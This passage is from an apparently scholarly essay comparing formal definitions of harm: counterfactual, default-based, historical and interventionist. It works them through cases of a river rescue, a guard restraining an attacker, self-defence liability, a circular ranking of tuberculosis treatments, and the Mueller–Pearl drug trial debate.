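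They also say that reasonable people might disagree about whether a rescue that spares the arm is possible. As with alerting Bob, the answer depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as an option. Veronica may have been physically able to use a gentler grip, but she had no time to think of it.

The verdict in the two-option model is less secure than it seems. When Beckers and colleagues analyse the self-driving car, they include variables for hitting the fence and for hitting the stationary car. We can do the same for Betty. Let W be 1 if Veronica wrenches Betty's arm, and R be 1 if the river carries Betty away, so that

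W = P

R = 1 − P

Betty's utility is 0 if R is 1, 0.9 if only W is 1, and 1 if neither is. In the story, P and W are 1 and R is 0. If we set P to 0 but hold R at its actual value of 0, Betty is safe with an unbroken arm, so H2 holds after all. If the default is being unhurt, Veronica therefore harmed Betty, although not strictly, because Betty would in fact have drowned without the rescue. The verdict has changed because the model now describes how the river and the grip affect her, even though it still includes no gentler rescue.

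Beckers and colleagues forbid holding parts of the outcome fixed, which is why they combine everything that matters to a person into a single variable. This rules out holding Betty's survival fixed. But neither being carried off by the river nor hitting a stationary car is part of the outcome, so the rule doesn't explain why the model of the rescue should be simpler than the model of the car case.

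### Three default actions

Under the Richens definition, Veronica has three plausible default actions, and the default utility for each is Betty's utility under that action. When Veronica can choose any of the three options, the BCH formulas give the same figures as the Richens definition.

| Default action | Matching default utility | Harm by breaking the arm | Benefit of that rescue | Harm by standing by |
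|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The same rescue | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A careful rescue | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row suits a passer-by with no duty to help. The second might suit an inquiry into a lifeguard who used the standard technique, if that technique sometimes breaks arms. The third suits a lifeguard trained in a safer grip. No row gives the verdict many people would want, that Veronica benefited Betty greatly and also harmed her a little. As with the permanent limp, Richens and colleagues compare whole outcomes, so each comparison gives either a harm or a benefit.

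If the careful rescue might fail, the rough pull can have both an expected harm and an expected benefit. Suppose a rough pull always saves Betty but breaks her arm, while a careful one spares her arm but has probability q of failing to save her. Compared with the careful rescue, the rough pull has an expected harm of 0.1 × (1 − q) and an expected benefit of 0.9 × q. As with the option of alerting Bob, extra weight on harm then favours the default, which here is the careful rescue. With no harm aversion, a rescuer pulls hard if the careful rescue has more than a 10% chance of failing, but with λ set to 8 she does so only if that chance is above 50%.

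### Before and after

Zhou's definition compares a person with how she was before, so it needs neither a list of options nor a default. Betty's arm was sound until Veronica's grip broke it, so Veronica harmed her in that respect. The definition also handles the cases that trouble Harman. The billionaire has less money than before, so the loss harmed him. The magician's patient has more of an arm than before, so the magician didn't harm him.

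An overall verdict is harder to reach, because it depends on how well off Betty was just before the rescue. She was choking and terrified, so judged by that moment alone, she is probably better off on the bank with a fracture. The improvement is much larger if we also count her as badly off because she had a minute to live, but that describes what would have happened without Veronica, so it relies on a counterfactual comparison.

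If Betty drowns, the river harms her by killing her, provided that death can make someone worse off than she was before. Shiffrin also counts storms, avalanches and treacherous waters as causes of harm. As with Alice watching the cart, whether Veronica also harms Betty by staying on the bank depends on whether an omission can be a cause. Zhou relies on common-sense judgments about causes instead of a particular theory. People may call a lifeguard's inaction a cause more readily than a passer-by's. If they do, the definition would depend indirectly on duty.

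Shiffrin challenges the historical account with a case in which someone prevents a rescue. Harry is about to save Betty when another person stops him. If Betty drowns as a result, Zhou can say that this person caused her death. But suppose Betty clings to a rock, cold but in the same condition as the hours pass, while someone keeps holding Harry back. One could reply that she has lost the prospect of rescue, but Shiffrin notes that Harry is still just about to help, so it is unclear what has got worse. If the reply is instead that Betty could have been better off, the historical account becomes the counterfactual one.

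### If Betty had refused

Neither Harman's list of bad states nor Zhou's comparison with the past depends on Betty's consent. Both treat the broken arm the same way whether she shouted for help or begged Veronica to leave her alone.

In the formal definitions, a refusal can affect whether a rescue counts as harm by changing the utilities. If Betty wants to die and the modeller uses her own preferences, drowning has a higher utility than survival, and the rescue harms her when the default is no rescue. But people also refuse help for other reasons. Betty may want to live and still tell Veronica to stay out of the water because she doesn't want Veronica to drown too. Her utilities are then the same as if she hadn't refused, and a rescue against her wishes benefits her by 0.9. If the modeller uses somebody else's view of what is good for Betty, as with the parent and the ice cream, even a wish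 to die might make no difference.

Consent could also affect the default. If Betty shouts to Veronica to pull as hard as she can, the rough rescue is a reasonable default, and the harm is 0. If Betty refuses any rescue, the obvious default is to leave her where she is. With her original utilities, the harm is again 0, because surviving with a broken arm is better than drowning. Choosing the default to match her refusal therefore makes it harder to find that overriding the refusal harmed her.

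Of these accounts of harm, only Shiffrin's refers directly to the person's will. If Betty didn't want to survive, being alive might clash with her will severely enough to be a harm. But the definition concerns her attitude to the condition she ends up in, not whether she gave permission. A woman who agreed to the rough pull would still not want a broken arm, so she would still be harmed.

In Shiffrin's view, permission matters mainly to whether a harm is justified. She thinks it is wrong to operate on someone for a pure benefit without evidence that she wants it, but Veronica needn't wait for Betty's agreement before saving her life. Shiffrin infers that people who don't want to be rescued have a greater burden to make that known. Feinberg's full definition left room for consent because it required a violation of the victim's rights, and someone who asked for a hard pull can hardly claim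 that it violated her rights. Later writers dropped that condition. On their definitions, a refusal that doesn't change how well Betty fares could make the rescue wrong, but not a harm.

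## The guard who restrains an attacker

Unlike Veronica, who injured and benefited the same person, someone who uses force on one person to protect another injures the first and benefits the second. Suppose Eve is about to attack Bob, which would lower his well-being by 10 units. A guard can stop her by wrestling her to the ground, which would lower her well-being by 2 units. These numbers are illustrative and leave out anything Eve hoped to gain.

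The Richens and BCH definitions each measure harm to one person at a time. Compared with doing nothing, the guard benefits Bob by 10 and harms Eve by 2. Deciding whether he did well overall also requires a rule for adding up harms and benefits to different people.

### The guard's calculation

The simplest rule is to add up the harms and the benefits across people. Richens and colleagues define harm for a single person, whom they call the user, so summing over people extends their definition. The trade-off theorem still holds for the sum because it holds for each person. The total benefit minus the total harm is the gain in total utility, which here is 10 − 2 = 8.

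An agent with harm aversion λ gives each unit of harm a weight of 1 + λ. If the default is to do nothing, standing by scores 0 and stepping in scores

10 − 2 × (1 + λ)

This is negative if λ is above 4, so such a guard watches Eve attack Bob.

If the default is to protect Bob, perhaps because that is the guard's job, stepping in scores 0. Standing by benefits Eve by 2, since she escapes her injury, but harms Bob by 10, so it scores

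2 − 10 × (1 + λ)

This is negative for any positive λ, so every harm-averse guard steps in. Greater harm aversion strengthens the guard's preference for using force under this default and weakens it under the other.

If the default is to do nothing and λ is 100, the highest value Richens and colleagues try for medicine, the guard would step in only if Eve's injury were less than about a hundredth as bad for her as her attack would be for Bob.

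We also have to measure each person's harm before adding if harm aversion is to stop an agent from sacrificing one person for others. If we add Bob's and Eve's utilities first, the total is −10 if the guard does nothing and −2 if he steps in. Applying the Richens formula to these totals gives stepping in a benefit of 8 and no harm, whatever λ is. By the same method, killing one person to save two would also count as harmless.

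### Attackers and bystanders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts attacks with a runaway trolley. The trolley is about to kill five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. If each life counts as 1 and the default is to do nothing, diverting the trolley scores 5 − (1 + λ), so an engineer with λ above 4 doesn't divert it. The guard's threshold was also 4, because the benefit is five times the harm in both cases. The formula doesn't account for the fact that Eve started the attack and the workman did nothing.

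Most people think it matters a great deal whether the person killed is a murderous attacker or an innocent person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the engineer who kills a workman to prevent a greater harm has a lesser-evil justification. The workman keeps his right not to be killed, so the good has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think someone owes compensation for his death. Someone who kills a murderous attacker has a liability justification. The attacker is liable to the harm, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances, and he has no claim to compensation.

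McMahan's *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) discusses defence as a way of shifting harm from one person to another. He later distinguished narrow proportionality, which limits the harm to people who are liable to some harm, from wide proportionality, which limits the harm to everyone else. If Victor throws a grenade that injures both his attacker, Andy, and a passer-by, Billy, it seems acceptable to injure Andy more than Andy would have injured Victor. Injuring Billy is acceptable only if it prevents considerably more harm than it causes.

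Harm aversion is a reasonable model of the second test, since it requires the benefit to exceed the harm by a fixed factor. It doesn't fit the first test. If the guard's tackle also knocks over Carol and costs her 2, stepping in scores 10 − 4 × (1 + λ), and the threshold for λ falls to 1.5, because Carol's injury counts against the tackle exactly as much as Eve's.

Some people are neither attackers nor uninvolved. In another of the Encyclopedia's cases, Jimmy is drowning and Sally could easily pull him out, but she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Jimmy can save himself by throwing a rock that knocks her into the river, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Sally had no duty to give up a finger to save him. But some philosophers, including Victor Tadros, argue that refusing an easy rescue made her responsible for his situation, so Jimmy or a third person may make her bear this larger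 cost. Others hold that she is liable only to wet shoes, the cost she should have accepted to rescue him.

### A baseline that depends on what Eve did

The BCH definition can distinguish Eve from Carol through their default utilities. Let Eve's utility be 0 if she is unhurt and −2 if the guard wrestles her down. She would have been unhurt if he had stood by, so condition H2 holds. If her default utility is 0, H1 also holds, and he harms her by 2. But a modeller could argue that someone who attacks another person can't expect to come away unhurt, and set her default at −2 or lower. H1 then fails, and the guard does her no harm.

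The second default is a moralized baseline, because it depends on how well off Eve is entitled to be, given what she has done. Beckers and colleagues don't discuss attackers, but they let the default vary with context, and either value would fit their definition. The guard also did no harm under Feinberg's original conditions, because he didn't violate Eve's rights.

To see how far the default should fall, let c be what the guard's force costs Eve, and let L be the amount of harm she has made herself liable to. If her default is −L, the BCH formula gives

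max{0, min(−L, 0) − (−c)} = max{0, c − L}

so only the excess over L counts as harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example where the excess is enormous. Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower. Angela may be liable to a shove, but she isn't liable to be killed.

Writers on self-defence disagree about what determines how much harm an attacker is liable to. McMahan and others hold that attackers who are less to blame are liable to less harm. Jonathan Quong replies with the case of two muggers who threaten identical attacks, one of them under mild coercion. He finds it implausible that a defender may use more force against the uncoerced mugger, and he argues that the amount depends on the importance of the right that the attacker threatens.

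Most accounts also assume that an attacker is liable only if she threatens to violate somebody's rights. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) argues instead that it is enough for her to be acting wrongly overall. This matters if the guard is protecting a dog, or a person who has agreed to the attack. If neither has a right against the attack, Eve's default under the usual assumption is being unhurt, and the guard harms her by stopping her.

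### Harmed but not wronged

On the rival view, Eve's default is unchanged, and the guard harms her without wronging her. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin takes this view of a villain justifiably harmed in self-defence. None of the villain's rights are infringed, and nobody owes him or his estate an apology or compensation. By contrast, Rodin holds that an innocent bystander who suffers bruised ribs in a justified rescue does have a claim.

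The two views differ in more than wording, even though both allow the guard to step in, because the moralized baseline depends on the ordinary one. To set L, we have to know how much harm Eve is liable to, and that harm can't already have L subtracted from it. To judge proportionality, we likewise have to count Angela's death as a very great harm before we can conclude that it is out of proportion to a slap.

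A moralized baseline also gives an agent that only minimises harm no reason to avoid unnecessary force. Suppose Eve is liable to lose up to 10 units of welfare, and the guard can stop her either by holding her, which lowers her welfare by 2, or by breaking her arm, which lowers it by 8. Neither counts as harm. If Eve's default stays low after the attack, breaking her arm once Bob is safe would not count as harm either. To prevent this, her default would have to depend on whether the force was needed, so it would no longer describe only how Eve ought to fare.

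Another approach keeps the baseline but gives less weight to harm to attackers. *The Limits of Self-Defense* uses the philosopher Seth Lazar's term "morally weighted" harm to compare defensive options when one of them wrongs somebody and another doesn't. If each unit of Eve's injury counted as, say, 0.1, stepping in would score 10 − 0.2 × (1 + λ), and the threshold for λ would rise from 4 to 49. The guard would still prefer holding Eve to breaking her arm, because her injury would count for something.

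The two approaches differ most when there are many attackers. Suppose a gang attacks Bob and the guard has to injure every member, doing 2 units of harm to each.

| How the guard counts injuries to attackers | Total harm with 10 attackers | Largest gang he will fight to spare Bob a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 20 | 4 |
| At a tenth | 2 | 49 |
| Not at all, up to L | 0 | No limit |

The table assumes that the guard has no harm aversion and fights only if the total harm is less than 10. The last row matches Frances Kamm's view that we should compare the threat with what the defender does to each attacker one at a time, and that if each comparison is acceptable, so is the whole. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that there is no limit on the number of attackers someone may kill to save one person, particularly if the attackers aren't fully to blame. One solution the Encyclopedia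 describes is that the badness of the killings can eventually outweigh their justification, which has the same effect as the middle row.

### When the guard is mistaken

Now suppose Eve was only running up to greet Bob. The guard thinks she is attacking Bob and wrestles her to the ground. Compared with doing nothing, his action harms Eve by 2 and benefits nobody.

With a moralized baseline, the result depends on whether Eve's default follows the facts or the guard's beliefs. Beckers and colleagues use "context" to mean what is true in the world, so a default that varies with the context follows the facts. Eve hasn't attacked anyone, so her default is still to be unhurt, and the guard harms her by 2 even if his mistake was reasonable. If the default followed his beliefs, her injury wouldn't count as a harm, even though she is innocent. On the rival view, the guard both harms and wrongs her,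 although he may not be to blame.

This raises the question of whether someone may use force on the guard. In McMahan's case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down nearby, rings her doorbell to ask for a phone, and she aims a shotgun at him. Philosophers disagree about whether she is liable to defensive harm. They also disagree about a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car, and about someone the wind blows down a well towards a person trapped at the bottom.

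| What makes a threatening person liable | Mistaken homeowner | Careful driver | Person blown down a well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for the threat | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Being morally responsible for it, even without blame (McMahan) | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Treating the victim as if he lacked a right that he has (Quong) | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
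| Being about to violate the victim's right, even without acting (Thomson) | Liable | Liable | Liable |

If a second guard injures the first one to protect Eve, a modeller who uses moralized baselines has to choose a row of this table before measuring how much harm the second guard did. McMahan's row is easiest to defend when the mistaken person took an optional risk. In a variation, the escaped murderer is a notorious child-killer, so the homeowner's evidence suggests that she has a duty to shoot. It seems unfair for her to lose her protection by doing what her evidence required, and a guard whose job is to protect Bob is in a similar position.

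Sometimes the apparent attacker causes the defender's mistake. A prankster points a realistic toy gun at someone and shouts, and a defender injures her. McMahan and Helen Frowe hold that the prankster is liable, because it is her fault that somebody had to get hurt. David Clark holds that she isn't liable, but that she loses her rights to complain, to receive compensation and to fight back. If only liability lowers the baseline, the defender harms her on Clark's view but not on McMahan's, although on both views she has no right to compensation.

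A guard usually has to act before he knows whether an attack is real. Suppose he thinks it is real with probability p, and minimises the expected total of BCH harm to Bob and Eve. Bob's default is to be unhurt, so the expected harm of standing by is 10p. If Eve's default is always to be unhurt, the expected harm of stepping in is c. If a real attack lowers her default by at least c, stepping in harms her only when there is no attack, so the expected harm is c × (1 − p). The guard steps in when p is above c/10 in the first case and above c/(10 + c) in the second.

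| Cost of the force to Eve | Probability needed, Eve's default always unhurt | Probability needed, default lowered by a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | He never steps in | 50% |
| 30 | He never steps in | 75% |

The moralized baseline hardly changes what the guard does when the force is mild. When the force is severe, the baseline determines whether he can ever do something worse to an attacker than the attacker was about to do to Bob, which narrow proportionality seems to allow.

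### Adding up harm to many people

In the current version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues say the most straightforward approach is to sum the harm to each person, but they don't think this is always right. Summing assumes that a unit of harm matters equally whoever suffers it, and it ignores who the victims are. A policy that causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems much worse if all 1,000 belong to one poor minority than if they are a random sample of the population.

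Beckers and colleagues think that a simple sum with suitable defaults avoids some of the problems of maximising utility. In their example, Billy is walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a transplant of a different organ. The hospital could kidnap him and use his organs to save all five. Beckers and colleagues assume by default that everybody continues in their current state of health, and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms no one.

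The formula gives this result only if the patients' default is to die of their diseases. If their default is instead their current state, alive with a failing organ at a utility of 0.5, then dying leaves them below it. The transplants would have saved them, so by leaving Billy alone the hospital harms each of them by 0.5, or 2.5 in total. The harm to Billy would be 1, so an agent that minimises total harm kidnaps him. The modeller therefore protects Billy by setting his default to staying healthy and the patients' default to dying.

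Beckers and colleagues also suggest a way to protect Billy that doesn't depend on the patients' default. The modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy shouldn't single out, which may include every group of up to, say, five people. We sum everyone's harm as before, but add a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the population is Billy and the five patients. If the hospital takes Billy's organs, the average harm is 1/6. Billy's harm of 1 exceeds it by 0.83, so a penalty of α applies and the total is 1 + α. If the hospital leaves him alone, each patient's harm of 0.5 exceeds the average by only 0.08, so no penalty applies and the total is 2.5. The hospital therefore leaves Billy alone if α is above 1.5. If every option singles out some group, the penalties cancel and the choice depends only on the sum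 of the harms.

The penalty does not depend on who started the attack, so it can protect Eve as well as Billy. Suppose the guard could also stop Eve with a siren that gives all 1,000 residents of the town a headache, a loss of 0.005 each and 5 in total. Wrestling her down causes a loss of only 2, but it singles her out, so with β at 1 the total is 2 + α. If α is above 3, the guard gives the whole town a headache to avoid injuring the attacker. A modeller could leave attackers off the list of protected groups, but that again requires judging what Eve deserves.

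### Uncertain harms

Beckers and colleagues also doubt that we should always multiply harms by their probabilities. In their example, a manufacturer must choose how fast its driverless cars travel. Driving at the speed limit has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. For the passenger, arriving quickly has a utility of 1, arriving more slowly 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. With a default of 1, their formula gives an expected harm of about 0.5 for the faster car and 0.1 for the slower one, excluding crashes that would happen at either speed. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the slower car, but most people would prefer the faster one, even knowing the figures.

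To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues apply a weighting function w to the probability of each context before multiplying:

weighted expected harm = Σ w(probability of the context) × harm in that context

If w treats a probability of one in two million as 0, the weighted harm is 0 for the faster car and still 0.1 for the slower one.

This matches what people do, but it isn't obvious that a manufacturer should copy them. A hold that kills one attacker in two million will kill about five people if guards use it ten million times, yet the weighted harm of those deaths is 0. The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the contexts. A 50% chance of an injury can be split into a million contexts with a chance of one in two million each, and the function gives all of them a weight of 0.

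People also give some small probabilities too much weight. Beckers and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who observed that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which significantly increased deaths. A common explanation is that people underweight rare events when they rely on their own experience, and overweight them when they read a description or after a recent shock.

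Beckers and colleagues use this to answer a puzzle from Norcross. Most people think that one premature death is a greater harm than five million moderate headaches. They also seem to think that the headaches are worse than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, since people accept that risk when they drive to the chemist for headache tablets. But they think that exposing five million people to a poisonous gas with the same risk is worse than one premature death, so the three judgments form a circle. Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of the gas, so these are two different harms and there is no circle. Beckers and colleagues suspect that ignoring the risk of driving may even be reasonable, because people value being able to drive as part of a normal life.

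Weighting probabilities works less well for a concern that Beckers and colleagues raise in their introduction. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as a lottery that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, but people find singling out a victim more troubling. Beckers and colleagues report that Heidari and colleagues deal with such cases by overweighting small probabilities. But if w(0.001) is 0.01 and w(1) is 1, a lottery among 1,000 people has a weighted harm of 10, compared with 1 for singling out a victim. The weighting therefore favours singling out a victim, and a modeller would need something like the penalty for disproportionate harm to reverse this result.

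Beckers and colleagues mention rules from decision theory for cases where nobody knows the probabilities, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case. A guard who follows this rule with our figures always steps in, because the worst he can do by using force is to harm Eve by 2, and the worst he can do by standing by is to harm Bob by 10. He would wrestle down everyone who ran towards Bob, however unlikely an attack was.

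## Three tuberculosis treatments that rank in a circle

Beckers and colleagues resolved Norcross's circle of deaths and headaches by arguing that people react differently to two equal risks. Sawant and Stensrud gave a medical example where the circle doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. A patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active disease, can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Two invented trials give the results below, and each outcome's utility is its rank from worst to best.

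| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1 in 6 | – | – |
| Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 2 | – | 3 in 6 | – |
| Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 3 | – | – | 5 in 6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5 in 6 | – | – |
| Cured, with side effects | 5 | – | 3 in 6 | – |
| Cured, without side effects | 6 | – | – | 1 in 6 |

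The strong antibiotics make patients so nauseous that half of them don't complete the course properly, which leaves them with a resistant infection.

Suppose a health service adopts a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. Between a half and two-thirds of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, so the service adopts them. Between a half and two-thirds would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so it switches to weak ones. Each change reduced harm, yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

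These are ranges because no trial shows how the same patient would fare on two treatments. Sawant and Stensrud show that the circle breaks only if outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated, which they consider contrived. For example, strong antibiotics would have to cure everyone who would have died untreated.

### A majority for each step

Sawant and Stensrud describe four groups of patients, from the healthiest to the weakest, to show that the circle can occur in a plausible population. Their appendix lists a full cure for the third group on weak antibiotics. This must be a misprint for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, because otherwise weak antibiotics would cure half of all patients instead of one in six. With that correction, the utilities are as follows.

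| Patients in every 6 | No treatment | Strong | Weak | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Weak, strong, none |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Strong, none, weak |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | None, weak, strong |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Weak, strong, none |

Four out of six patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, four do better on weak than on strong, and four do better on none than on weak. Each patient's ranking is consistent, but a different four make up the majority each time. Voters' majority preferences among three candidates can form a circle for the same reason.

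Counting patients also leaves out how much each one gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud point out that a patient who escapes death counts the same as one who is cured either way but avoids side effects. The Richens definition measures the size of each loss, and with these utilities the treatments no longer rank in a circle. Comparing any two of them in either direction gives an expected harm and an expected benefit of 2/3 each.

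The harm of strong antibiotics compared with weak ones equals the benefit of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. By the trade-off theorem, the treatment that does less harm relative to another therefore has the higher expected utility, so this ranking can't be circular. All three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5, so they tie. The example is a good argument against minimising the number of patients harmed, but not against measuring how badly they are harmed.

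Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing expected utilities directly, which removes the circle but makes the ranking depend on the utility scale. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first with an expected utility of 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. If the utilities are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking is reversed. The outcomes are in the same order on both scales, and Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments.

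### One default, or a new one each time

Even if we count only patients, the circle depends on changing the baseline. The health service measured strong antibiotics against no treatment, then weak antibiotics against strong ones. If it had measured every treatment against one default, each would have had a single number. In the population with four groups, the proportions of patients harmed are as follows.

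| Default | No treatment | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The treatments don't rank in a circle in any row. Koch and Imai report, from a companion paper published in 2026, that a single loss function covering a patient's outcomes under every option always gives transitive preferences. This means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

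But the table contains three different rankings, and each ranks the treatment used as its default first. Fixing the default ensures that the ranking is consistent, but not that it is right, so the choice of default needs a separate justification.

Using no treatment as the default has the advantage that the default doesn't change when a new drug arrives, but then leaving patients untreated never counts as harm. Sawant and Stensrud define harm relative to the existing standard of care, which is what the patient would probably have received otherwise. But that standard depends on the order in which treatments are tested. If researchers had tested the weak antibiotics first, the service would have rejected them in favour of no treatment and then adopted the strong ones, whereas in the original order it ended up with the weak ones. Comparing each treatment with the best option for each patient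 avoids both problems, but it doesn't rank the three treatments here because each is best for two patients in six.

Extra weight on harm makes the default matter more. On the scale where strong antibiotics have an expected utility of 6 and no treatment about 4.2, an agent using the Richens definition with the harm aversion λ set to 3 leaves patients untreated if no treatment is the default, and keeps them on weak antibiotics if those are the default. Sawant and Stensrud find a similar effect when they count patients. If a patient harmed weighs more than twice as much as a patient helped, the service never replaces no treatment with strong antibiotics, or strong antibiotics with weak ones. Above five times, it also never goes back from weak antibiotics to no treatment, which breaks the circle only because the service keeps whatever it already uses.

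### What a trial can't reveal

Mueller and Pearl (2022) defend the counterfactual approach in *Personalized Decision Making* with a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on whether anyone dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results, but they argue that patients would see them differently. If the drug also relieves pain, everyone would want it in the first case. In the second, only patients in great pain, or those who believed they were immune to its dangers, might take it.

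Let s₁ be the proportion of patients who survive with the drug and s₀ the proportion who survive without it. By the trade-off theorem, the trial fixes only the proportion saved minus the proportion killed, which is s₁ − s₀. The two survival rates also set limits on the proportion killed:

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ killed ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁)

The lower limit holds because a drug that reduces survival by 10 points must kill at least 10% of patients. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when nobody knows the causal model. The two limits are equal only if everyone or no one dies in one arm of the trial. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the limits allow the share of patients killed by the drug to be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

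Mueller and Pearl narrow the range by adding a survey of outcomes among people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Researchers usually distrust such data because people who choose a drug may differ from those who avoid it, but here that difference is useful. In Mueller and Pearl's invented example, the trial results for men and women are almost identical.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
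| Survive in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug outside the trial | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |
| Saved by the drug | 49% | 28% |
| Killed by the drug | 21% | 0% |

We can work out the last two rows for men as follows.

1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 70% of 70%, or 49% of all men. The trial found that only 49% of men survive with the drug, so every man who would avoid it would die if he took it.
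2. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 70% of 30%, or 21% of all men. The trial found that only 21% survive without the drug, so every man who would choose it would die without it.
3. The drug therefore saves the 49% who choose it and survive, and would kill the 21% who avoid it and survive.

The same steps show that the drug kills no women. Based on the trial alone, the proportion killed could be anywhere from 0 to 21% for either sex, so men are at the top of the range and women at the bottom. Real data will rarely give such exact answers, and Mueller and Pearl say they chose an extreme case.

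### Harm as an experiment measures it

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast this approach with what they call interventionist harm. A treatment harms a patient in the interventionist sense if her expected utility is lower with it than without it, given everything relevant that is known about her. An ideal trial can measure both expectations. By this definition, a drug that saves 10% and kills 10% does no harm unless something distinguishes the two groups in advance.

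They say they promote neither approach, but most of their arguments are against the counterfactual one. Doctors often have two accepted treatments with the same death rate. Some patients might die on one treatment but would have lived on the other, yet a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard of care. If doing no harm in medical ethics means meeting that standard, then harm in medicine can't be counterfactual harm.

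Sarvet and Stensrud also claim that when policymakers optimise a counterfactual utility, "in general, more people will die". This is true almost by definition, because a rule that lets another aim override minimising deaths can at best match a rule that always picks the treatment with the fewest deaths. A harm-averse agent does worse when it withholds treatment 2. Defenders can reply that the number of deaths isn't all that matters. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that nobody can ever observe which patients a drug killed, so no one could check whether the extra deaths had achieved anything.

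Lawyers do ask whether a patient would have lived but for the doctor's action. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that this may not need counterfactuals either, if doctors are liable only when it was certain that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. An experiment could establish both certainties. But American civil courts generally ask only whether something is more likely than not, and under that standard the two approaches differ. Mueller and Pearl's drug killed every patient who died after taking it if it saves 10% and kills 10%, but none of them if it does nothing. A court would need to know which is true, and the trial can't show that.

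In a later exchange, Mueller and Pearl argued that only a counterfactual analysis could detect the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the survey also measured whether each man would choose the drug. Taking it raises the death rate from 30% to 100% among men who would avoid it, and lowers the rate from 100% to 30% among those who would choose it. An interventionist can therefore find the harm and identify whom it affects. If every man follows his own choice, 70% survive, compared with 49% if all take the drug.

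They prove that the agreement always holds when the outcome is life or death and researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data. The data then show that a drug kills some people who would otherwise have lived if and only if they also show that it raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who wouldn't.

This is a good reply to the example, but it doesn't resolve the whole dispute. The two analyses agree on whether there is harm, though that leaves open how much weight the harm should have. The result also doesn't extend to outcomes with more than two levels. In the tuberculosis example, the first trial alone proves that at least a third of patients would do worse on strong antibiotics than with no treatment. Yet the expected utilities on the original scale are equal, so there is no interventionist harm.

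### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues reduce the dispute to one number. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn would treat a patient whenever the drug saves more people than it kills. Mueller and Pearl seem to suggest treating only if

saved > (1 + λ) × killed

so the first rule is the second with λ at zero. Beckers and colleagues think that both sides are missing something. Their objections to using no treatment as the default apply to Mueller and Pearl, and their objections to maximising expected utility apply to the others. They add that the debate concerns one patient at a time, while health policy also has to consider groups. Their own measure of harm would need the same missing evidence, however, since it also depends on what would have happened to each patient.

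Prevention raises the question of whether a death that a drug causes should count more than a death that it could have prevented. Suppose a man in Mueller and Pearl's example arrives unconscious, so nobody can ask whether he would choose the drug. The drug would save 49% of men like him and kill 21%. If λ is above 1.33, the rule withholds the drug, and 280 more of every 1,000 such men die than if they all received it.

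The argument for the extra weight is that a doctor who gives the drug kills some of her patients, whereas the disease kills those she leaves untreated. Sarvet and Stensrud observe that this counts giving the drug as an act but not withholding it. If giving the drug is already normal practice, withholding it becomes the act, and the extra weight applies to the deaths of the 49% whom withholding would kill. With the same λ, the drug is forbidden when withholding it is the default and required when giving it is the default.

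The man has little reason to share the doctor's concern. His chance of surviving is 49% with the drug and 21% without it, and as far as survival goes, dying from the drug is no worse for him than dying from the disease. He might still care who is responsible for his death, or refuse to let anyone risk killing him with the drug. Those are reasons to ask patients what weight to use, where possible, instead of writing it into a policy.

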